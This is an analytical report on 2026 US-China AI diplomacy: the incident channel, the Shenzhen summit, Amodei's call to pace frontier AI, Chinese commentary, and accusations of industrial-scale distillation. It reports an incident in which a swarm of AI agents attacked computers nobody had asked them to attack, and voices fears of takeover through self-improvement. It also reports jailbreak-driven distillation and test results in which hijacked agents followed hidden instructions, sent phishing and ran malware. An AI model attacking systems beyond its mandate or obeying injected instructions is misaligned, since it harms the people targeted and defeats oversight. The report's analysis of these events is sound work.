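Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York four days before Xi's talks at the White House. Afterwards, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said that "moving from opaque to more transparency" was very important for the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). Greer said American export controls had not been on the AI agenda, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

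The first Chinese account was much shorter. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains one sentence on the subject, reporting that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". It does not mention the American proposal, even though China accepted an incident channel within the week. Chinese negotiators probably did not yet have approval to accept it, and state media do not usually announce a foreign proposal before the leadership has decided how to respond.

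On 24 September the Chinese Commerce Ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, described the New York meeting as the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI, although their officials had already met in Geneva in 2024. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the full phrase, which refers to the first dialogue on AI under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round. The meeting was also the two countries' first AI dialogue of any kind since Trump returned to office.

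The phrase shows that responsibility had moved from the diplomats and security officials who ran the Geneva talks to the tariff negotiators who were now running their successor. This helps because the trade teams meet often and have a working relationship to protect, but it also exposes the AI dialogue to trade disputes. The tariff truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027. The Chinese government has also let other disputes interrupt security talks before, suspending arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

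### The Washington agreement, 24–26 September

Before Xi's visit, Trump played down what they might agree on. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). He also wrote on social media that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times.

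At the White House, Xi urged the two countries to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He proposed that they continue their dialogue, jointly prevent misuse of AI and keep it under human control. The remark about guarding against each other was probably aimed at export controls, which Chinese officials had also criticized in Geneva. Xi offered cooperation on safety as part of a wider opening, whereas the American negotiators had kept chips out of the AI talks.

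The two governments' written commitments were narrower than either leader's speeches. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement to set up a communication channel for incidents. Item seven of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the same two commitments in almost the same words, so officials must have negotiated the language together.

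The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese ministry said "in November 2026". Neither government defined an incident, named the offices that would send and receive warnings or set a deadline for reporting. In New York, Bessent had spoken of national security incidents, but the agreed language covers "AI incidents" of any kind, or "SI incidents" in the American version.

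"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept writing "artificial intelligence". The technology's name matters little, but the episode is a useful warning because the White House announced an agreement that the Chinese government politely declined to confirm.

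The Chinese ministry added that the two countries' armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, so a warning about a runaway commercial model might go through a different channel from one about a military drone.

### The week of the Shenzhen summit

Bessent made the most detailed American offer of the year in New York on 10 November. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a nonprofit, that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected an exchange of the methods each side uses to test its most advanced models ahead of release and to make sure that people stay in charge. He also warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*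 (2026).

In May Bessent had talked of spreading American practices to the world, and now he was talking of an exchange. An exchange is more attractive to a rival because it assumes that Chinese laboratories and regulators have something to teach. But he was still describing what one side expected. Neither government's September text mentions testing methods, nor do the Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen summit.

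On 16 November, three days before that summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls with a new interim rule. A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one in a foreign data center and use it over the internet. The rule restricts this remote access to advanced chips and servers and increases scrutiny of processor exports to several countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Chinese buyers could still apply for Nvidia's less advanced H200 chip, although Bessent said they had ordered few.

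The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury, which led the AI dialogue with China, helped write a new restriction on Chinese AI less than a week after its secretary called for a constructive relationship.

China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Global Times (2026) that the United States needed to take concrete steps to undo the damage. But Xi did not cancel or postpone the meeting. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

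Americans and Chinese can fairly read this sequence in very different ways. Bessent treats safety and competition as separate subjects, and by that standard the rule broke no promise, because the United States had never offered to relax its controls in exchange for talks. Someone who accepts Xi's view that the two countries should not guard against each other would see the rule as a refusal of what he had asked for in September. The rule is weak evidence about whether the United States would keep an AI agreement, but strong evidence that it will not slow its efforts to stay ahead just because talks are under way. Xi's decision to go ahead is also weak evidence of commitment, since the AI talks required little of him and he had a summit to host.

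### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. They agreed to map out an "action plan" for the relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".

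The Chinese account does not confirm this. According to Global Times, citing Xinhua, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", but the report does not mention military decisions. That general phrase cannot be read as a military promise, because Xi had used almost the same words at the White House in September, when nobody claimed that the leaders had made one.

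The American evidence consists entirely of spoken remarks. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Frudd (2026) noted in *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article, that the White House had not answered the newspaper's request for more information by publication. No known White House document contains the military wording, whereas the September agreement appeared in a fact sheet within a day of the summit's end.

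Bessent also gave two versions of the commitment in the same interview. In the first, humans take part in "any military decisions" that involve the technology. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would forbid a drone from choosing its own target, while the second would allow it if a general had approved the operation. The second would also fit better with American plans, since Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

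China's silence does not prove Bessent was wrong. The White House omitted the AI dialogue from its account in May, and Xinhua omitted the notification proposal on 20 September, but both governments later put the dialogue and the proposal in writing. Xi may have agreed in conversation to something his officials had not yet cleared for publication. Bessent may equally have heard a general remark about human control and given it a more precise meaning. Given what happened with "super intelligence", the military agreement is best treated as an American claim until a Chinese official repeats it.

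### The November round and the Miami summit

The AI dialogue may not have met in November as promised. Neither government is known to have announced a separate session. In September, The Korea Times took the "next exchange" in the White House fact sheet to mean the leaders' meeting at APEC. Bessent's speech fits that reading, since he said the Shenzhen summit itself would advance the dialogue. If so, the November round consisted of whatever part of their hour together Trump and Xi spent on AI, plus any unreported conversations among their staff.

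By comparison, the new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced it on the day of the summit, as Ng reported. Officials were evidently willing to publicize technical meetings that week. Specialists may have discussed AI in private, but a session on testing methods would have been an easy success to announce. The incident channel also has no public opening date. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

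Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, the unresolved issues include tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce. Neither government has publicly listed an AI agreement among its goals for the meeting. The action plan would be a natural place for one, and a joint text could clarify what the leaders meant in Shenzhen.

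### Where the agreements fall

The table sorts the main commitments into the four kinds of offer: talks, incident warnings, shared methods and limits. It leaves out the Geneva meeting because the delegations there agreed only that they were interested in talking.

| Commitment | Kind of offer | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023: hold government talks on AI | Talks | Both governments, in writing |
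| Lima, November 2024: keep humans in control of nuclear use | Limit | Both governments, in writing |
| Beijing, May 2026: launch a new AI dialogue | Talks | A Chinese spokesman formally, Bessent in an interview |
| Washington, September 2026: hold an AI dialogue, next in November | Talks | Both governments, in writing |
| Washington, September 2026: set up an incident channel | Incident warnings | Both governments, in writing |
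| New York, November 2026: exchange testing practices | Shared methods | Bessent only |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: keep humans in military decisions | Limit | Bessent only |

The two limits concern how armed forces use AI. Neither would slow the development of more powerful models, so they require far less than the mutual restraint that Amodei and others have proposed. Limits on use can still be hard to trust, because a foreign government cannot see whether an officer considered a decision or just pressed a button, and the software in a drone can change overnight.

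None of the seven commitments contains a check on compliance. Talks hardly need one, because each side can see whether the other turns up. A check matters more for an incident channel, because a government that receives no warning cannot tell whether there was no incident or the other side failed to report one. Under the present terms, there is almost no chance of catching a violation of the military limits in time, so each government has to rely on its beliefs about the other's interests. Those beliefs are reassuring about nuclear launch, where a machine's mistake could destroy both countries, but much less so about drones, where a faster decision may win a battle.

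## How Chinese commentary reads American AI companies and their calls to slow down

None of the limits that Washington and Beijing have discussed would slow the development of AI itself. In September 2026 the head of an American company proposed a limit that would do so, and Chinese state newspapers attacked it as a plan to hold China back.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Two developments had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei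 feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

Under his proposal, companies would keep training models and making progress but take enough time to make the models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Amodei wants the agreement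 with authoritarian governments to limit military uses of biology and AI systems' ability to improve themselves, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026).

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes Amodei's argument that democracies could slow down only by the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, or those projects might pull ahead. To protect that lead, Amodei wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to act against distillation. He also wanted AI companies to tighten their security to prevent theft of their model weights. He hoped these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a phrase that Global Times highlighted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*. In the same essay, Amodei wrote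 that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation.

The controls matter to the plan because they affect whether American companies can slow down and stay ahead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and slow to two-thirds of their normal speed. If Chinese companies continue at full speed, they will catch up in 18 months. If chip controls cut Chinese progress to half speed, the American lead will instead grow to nine months of normal progress over the same period. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Amodei thinks the controls make a slowdown feasible, and why someone in Beijing might think America would lose nothing by slowing down.

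Other American developers supported him. Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to let independent evaluators into the company. Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

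### How Anthropic's position changed

In January 2026 Amodei already considered AI an existential risk, but he thought slowing it down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. He said he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian governments to stop, given the technology's economic and military value and the lack of any way to enforce a deal. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, treats the September essay as a change from that view.

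In May, Anthropic published a paper on keeping America ahead. It called the chip controls "incredibly successful" and attributed the strength of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation.

Anthropic made two rather different statements in June. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reported that the company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition, share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. He did not propose a mutual slowdown with China. Other countries could join the coalition by meeting its standards, but these included rejecting AI-powered repression, so the present Chinese government is very unlikely to have seen this as an invitation.

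By July, Amodei was asking for bans on selling powerful chips to Chinese AI companies and on industrial-scale distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. He denied ever having wanted to ban open-weight models. In September he added calls for a voluntary slowdown and for seeking Chinese agreement. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the new incident channel with China and repeated that the United States should coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

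Over these ten months Amodei changed his mind about slowing down but not about chip controls. He says he wants both, and that is a simpler explanation than the one a suspicious reader could reach, that he mainly wants the controls and safety is his latest argument for them. He had argued for the controls openly for months and the government already had them in place, so he hardly needed a pretext.

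### Who answered, and how

More senior Chinese officials said less about Amodei. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun discussed the essay on 14 September only because a reporter asked. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports his warning about fearmongering and "vicious competition". In those remarks he did not accuse Amodei of seeking profit or reject the idea of slowing down.

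Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, did not mention the slowdown. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* describes his 13 September article as one of the clearest accounts so far of the dangers Beijing sees in AI. Chen's article appeared in a magazine run by China's internet regulator a day after Amodei's essay, but there is no sign that anyone coordinated the timing. He warned first of a political risk, saying that "hostile forces" could use AI to spread rumors and stir up confrontation cheaply and on a large scale.

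He also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. He did not allege that anyone had used them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He thought that better target-finding algorithms could give a state the initiative in war.

Chen and Amodei agree that powerful models can find and exploit software flaws at great speed. But Chen's remedy is stronger Party control of the technology and a national system for preventing AI risks. China Daily put the second proposal in its headline, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The company that now proposes a slowdown made one of the models that worry Chen. Dima (2026) reports in *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* that Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, concluded that China approaches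 AI safety as a contest with adversaries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution read Chen's article more narrowly, as a call for Beijing to move faster in using AI to find weaknesses and defend against new kinds of attackers. Both readings fit the text, and neither implies that Chen was replying to Amodei.

The newspapers were far more direct. China Daily described the support from Altman and Musk as "a coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win favorable policies in Washington and keep investors excited. It compared the companies to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Yet the same article supported the planned dialogue between the two governments and accepted that some AI risks need joint management, according to quotations in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

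Global Times presented the essay as a plan for America to first choke off China's technology and then offer to negotiate. This is a little unfair, because Amodei wrote that his three steps need not happen strictly in order. The newspaper followed its editorial with interviews and a long investigation of the companies' finances. Foreign readers sometimes gave its words too much authority. Alberto, for example, attributed the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, when it came from an editorial in a state-run newspaper.

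Academic writing was calmer. An AI governance institute at Fudan University described the evidence behind Anthropic's June statement, including the claim that the length of task a model can handle doubles about every four months. It reported that Anthropic had proposed a pause, with strict limitations, to give alignment research time to catch up. This slightly overstates the proposal, since Anthropic had asked only for the option to pause, but it is a fairer summary than any in the newspapers.

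Complaints about containment have support at the top of the Chinese system. Chen warned that countries with an advantage in AI may use national security as a reason to restrict technology and monopolize standards, and The Business Times said this echoed a speech Xi gave in July. The charge that Amodei is protecting his company's profits comes only from newspapers and the scholars they interviewed. A negotiator should take the complaint about chips much more seriously than the speculation about Amodei's motives.

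### Whether the leaders gain from a freeze

In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, the director of a Beijing technology institute, argues that American AI companies want to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Some Americans said much the same. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, told people to "stop pretending" that the motive was purely altruistic. He called the proposed slowdown regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that protect it from competitors.

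Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

Amodei wrote openly that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Whether a freeze would favor the leader depends on what would happen without one, and a leader about to lose its lead would gain a lot from a freeze. Chinese commentators think the American lead is disappearing. The Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites a Stanford report that puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent.

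Amodei, by contrast, argued in July that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, so the American lead should last or grow under strict chip controls. If he is right, American companies would have more to gain from racing, and a slowdown would be a real sacrifice. Test scores alone cannot settle the disagreement, because companies whose models score almost equally today may have very different amounts of computing power for building the next ones.

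The timing of Amodei's essay is weak evidence either way, because several things could explain it. According to Global Times, the essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion in a share sale at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Zhang suggested that a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like responsible leadership. But Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, had caused alarm with a public warning days earlier, and Amodei had been warning about AI since well before the share sale.

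The other executives' support for a freeze suggests that the leading company isn't the only one that would gain, since its rivals should otherwise have objected. But their support may also be self-interested, because a company that has fallen behind has its own reason to want the leader to slow down.

Liu Dian, a scholar at Fudan's China Institute, told Global Times that regulation would slow newer companies more than the leaders, because large companies can more easily afford audits and compliance. Amodei's proposal in his June essay would partly address this concern, since it would require testing only for models above a certain amount of compute. That would spare most small companies but not the leaders' most important competitors, the companies just behind them.

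A selfish motive need not make the offer worthless, because if Anthropic gains from a freeze, it has a reason to keep one. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, made the more serious accusation when he told Qi that the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". That describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which Amodei's evaluators matter more than his motives because reliable checks help more than good intentions.

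### Whether the offer depends on containment

Amodei asked for China's cooperation in the same essay in which he said he wanted to slow China's progress and widen America's lead. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called this contradictory, and it is the Chinese critics' strongest argument.

Amodei's plan is better described as a hard bargain. He believes that American companies can slow down only if they are ahead, because otherwise less careful developers would reach dangerous capabilities first. The chip controls are supposed to create room for safety work. A Chinese official could understand all this and still refuse, because the plan would ask China to accept limits while it remained behind and offer it no additional chips in return. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would even look like if Washington also restricted China's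 access to the computing power it needs.

Lee's question has a partial answer. If Washington will keep the controls whatever China does, they are no reason for China to reject a slowdown that would otherwise make it safer. An out-of-control model could harm Chinese networks whether or not Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's best chips. But the controls could still affect how China judges Washington's intentions, and a government that expects its rival to exploit every advantage will want more protection before it agrees to hold back.

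Some American critics also think pursuing a larger lead is dangerous. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Beijing might fear that an overwhelming American lead would end its chance to act, and so move against Taiwan or American AI projects first. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses Amodei of pushing for an AI Cold War and cites his remark to CBS News that he has a "hawkish position on China".

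The plan's urgency also depends on Amodei's forecast that the next three to five years will be the most important ones geopolitically. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points out that in January 2025 he expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027, while the company's May 2026 paper looked to 2028. A shift of a year or so is a small error for such a forecast, but a Chinese government that must accept second place during the decisive period will reasonably ask when that period ends.

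President Trump called the demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. He was reacting to one half of the plan, the slowdown, and Global Times was reacting to the other half, the controls. American companies might well lose their lead if they slowed down without the controls, and the controls would be plain competition if no slowdown came with them.

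### Whether the companies have slowed

Anthropic had not slowed its own work by mid-September. Global Times cites The Wall Street Journal for this and also lists the company's computing deals: $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale, about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX and more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. It also mentions OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in early September.

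The release is poor evidence because it came before the essay. The contracts are better evidence, since a company that expected a long pause would be unlikely to commit so much money. But Amodei had never promised a pause, and Anthropic also needs computing power to serve its customers, so the deals are weak evidence of how fast it intends to improve its models. The newspaper published its investigation six days after the essay, too soon for even a sincere company to have much to show. Some companies later paused parts of their work.

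Anthropic had promised to give evaluators access, and by November it had begun working with them. Puel considers Anthropic the first AI laboratory to commit to such measures without waiting for others, but calls the measures modest. Such access is riskier for a company that has something to hide, so granting it is some evidence of sincerity.

Outside evaluation of Anthropic is weaker evidence for Beijing than for Washington. Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator is METR, which is American, and a Chinese official has no obvious reason to believe what one American organization reports about another. The evaluators also check how carefully Anthropic works, not how fast. Amodei wrote that companies may need government support before they can legally coordinate a slower pace, so their failure to slow down together could reflect competition law as well as insincerity.

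Some Chinese commentary would dismiss anything the Americans said. Qi's article describes both the companies' call to slow down and House Speaker Mike Johnson's opposing position as attempts to contain China. Johnson had said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China.

The suspicion has some basis, because American companies have used the Chinese threat before when it suited them. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. It would be reasonable to conclude that American statements about AI carry almost no information, in which case they should hardly change a reader's opinion. Qi's experts instead count both positions as further proof of hostility.

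### Why governments got a warmer reception

Chinese commentary on cooperation between the two governments was much friendlier. People's Daily supported it in its Zhong Sheng column in June, and Global Times did on 18 September, the same day it published its long attack on the American executives. Yuyuantantian's post about joint responsibility followed on 27 September. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who told Global Times that Amodei was protecting his company's competitive advantage, has also written in favor of government cooperation.

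Diplomatic timing explains part of this. Zhong Sheng's article appeared the month after Xi and Trump agreed to start a dialogue, and Yuyuantantian's appeared just after their Washington summit. In late August, before the summit, the same account was calling Anthropic a byword for hegemony. But timing does not explain the attacks on Amodei, which continued during the week when officials were preparing for talks in New York. If Beijing wanted a quiet press before the summit, it did not apply this to articles about American companies.

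Dislike of the speaker may also influence the commentary. Li Yang's column *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026) appeared in China Daily in July, so the newspaper was already using competition as an explanation before Amodei proposed a slowdown. However, Qi's article also criticized a government official, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for wanting to stay ahead of China. It appeared four days before Bessent led the American side in New York.

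The terms of the offers probably explain the most about how they were received. The governments asked each other to attend meetings and report incidents, while Amodei wanted China to accept limits on its most advanced AI and do without American chips. Beijing can evidently tolerate containment when cooperation asks little of it, since Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen summit three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. A better test would be an offer of mutual limits from a company that did not also demand export controls, or from a government that did demand them. OpenAI's later proposal for agreed limits on AI gives Chinese commentators another company offer to judge.

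Commentary is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately want. In mid-September a reader of Global Times might have expected Beijing to reject any American proposal on AI safety, yet Chinese negotiators accepted an incident channel that month. The articles are consistent with a leadership that would never limit its AI development, one that would limit it in exchange for chips, and one that has not decided. Editors also choose which scholars to quote, so agreement among the quoted experts is weak evidence of how much the government's advisers agree.

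### The warning in Qiushi

Qiushi, the Party's theoretical journal, published a warning in November about an "intelligence explosion", the runaway growth in ability that might follow if AI systems kept building better successors. That danger is very close to the first of the two that made Amodei change his mind.

Observers disagree about what the warning means. It could mean that influential people in the Party now fear recursive self-improvement enough to discuss limits on it with Washington. But a Party theorist could use the same danger to argue for tighter control at home, as Chen did with hacking and disinformation, or for moving faster so that an American breakthrough does not leave China helpless. An article in Qiushi shows that the Party allows its own press to discuss the idea, which makes it easier for an official to raise it. A Chinese request to put self-improvement on the agenda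 of the AI dialogue would be much stronger evidence that Beijing wants a limit.

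## How American officials and companies read Chinese AI firms and Beijing's proposals

Chinese commentators mostly question the motives of American AI companies, while American officials more often accuse Chinese companies of specific acts, above all copying American models to build their own. If the accusations are true and the Chinese government knew about the copying, Washington has some reason to expect China to cheat on an AI agreement too.

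### The accusation of "industrial-scale" copying

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about distillation. He wrote that entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to hide, along with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. In a passage that Asia Times quoted, he also conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of the companies responsible and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

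Most of the public evidence comes from American companies. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers in 2024 saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's programming interface, and Google later reported similar attempts on its Gemini models. In February 2026 OpenAI sent its accusations to the House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party. Yusuf Mahmood cited them in testimony to the committee that April and predicted that such methods would naturally escalate until China's security services were supporting them.

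Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Next Web. It later told lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used over 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reported. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily produce. No single account would look suspicious, so Anthropic must have inferred the campaign from links between thousands of them, and only Anthropic has the logs. The White House memo apparently did not deter the operators, since the campaign continued for six weeks afterwards.

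Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Fox News that the gains from the copying were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely.

The government's fullest case is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that the country's signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies published on 8 September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and lists dozens of American models they allegedly copied. The agencies write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into operating as if it were a MiniMax product.

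The agencies have weaker evidence for their claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but they count the copied text in billions of tokens (fragments of words), while developers train large models on trillions. Klein's account is more plausible. He thinks distillation mainly copies the late stage of training that refines a finished model, where a fairly small amount of good data can matter a lot.

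The agencies also write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and their section on attribution repeats this without explaining how they know. Knowing about the companies' actions is much less than directing them. If the government knew and did nothing, it tolerated rule-breaking that benefited it. That is relevant to a future agreement, but it does not show that the government would break its own promise.

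Some of the dates do not fit together either. The advisory says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But by the agencies' own account, DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until around August. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The mistake makes the advisory easy to dismiss for anyone in Beijing who wants to, but it does not refute the evidence about accounts.

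### How China answers

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. It called the accusation baseless, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that American companies, by their own reports, extensively distill Chinese models. It also complained that American security agencies were serving the interests of individual companies, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. In the same statement, it said it was willing to hold the AI dialogue the two presidents had agreed on.

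The ministry did not specifically deny that Chinese companies had used fake accounts, but it called the geographical restrictions they had allegedly evaded in American user agreements "unfair terms". Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, and that the companies the Associated Press contacted did not immediately respond. Earlier, when the State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad, TechRadar noted that the Chinese Embassy had said Beijing attached great importance to intellectual property.

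The Chinese charge of a double standard is only partly fair. Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to use and adapt, so an American company that trains on an open Chinese model usually has permission. Anthropic, by contrast, forbids Chinese-owned companies to use Claude at all. The charge is more convincing as an objection to limits on who may buy access than as a defense of how Chinese companies got it.

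In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to the accusations by writing that "open source is not open season on American IP" and that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table", according to Güldoğan (2026), in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*. On the day of the September advisory, he made two claims that are hard to reconcile. At an event in Washington, he warned that there would be "no day after tomorrow if China wins", as The Straits Times reported in *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, and he said that America could not pause because the Chinese would not. In Dallas, he said the Chinese could never get ahead because they only copied, according to El Financiero's *EU advierte que ‘no habrá pasado mañana’ si China toma delantera* (2026).

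If Chinese companies depended on copying as heavily as Bessent and the agencies claim, an American pause would slow them too, because they would soon have nothing newer to copy. They could race ahead during a pause only if they had substantial abilities of their own, and the government's tests fit that possibility better.

### What the government's tests found

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese AI models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Under a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and ran malware.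 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

Those results show poor security, which is a good reason not to let DeepSeek's agents handle a company's email, but an easily hijacked agent endangers Chinese users as much as American ones. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, which is better evidence of political control than the security flaws are.

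Later evaluations are more useful for judging the race. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models in April, while DeepSeek's own tests suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as one might for students and exam questions. On the resulting scale, a 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

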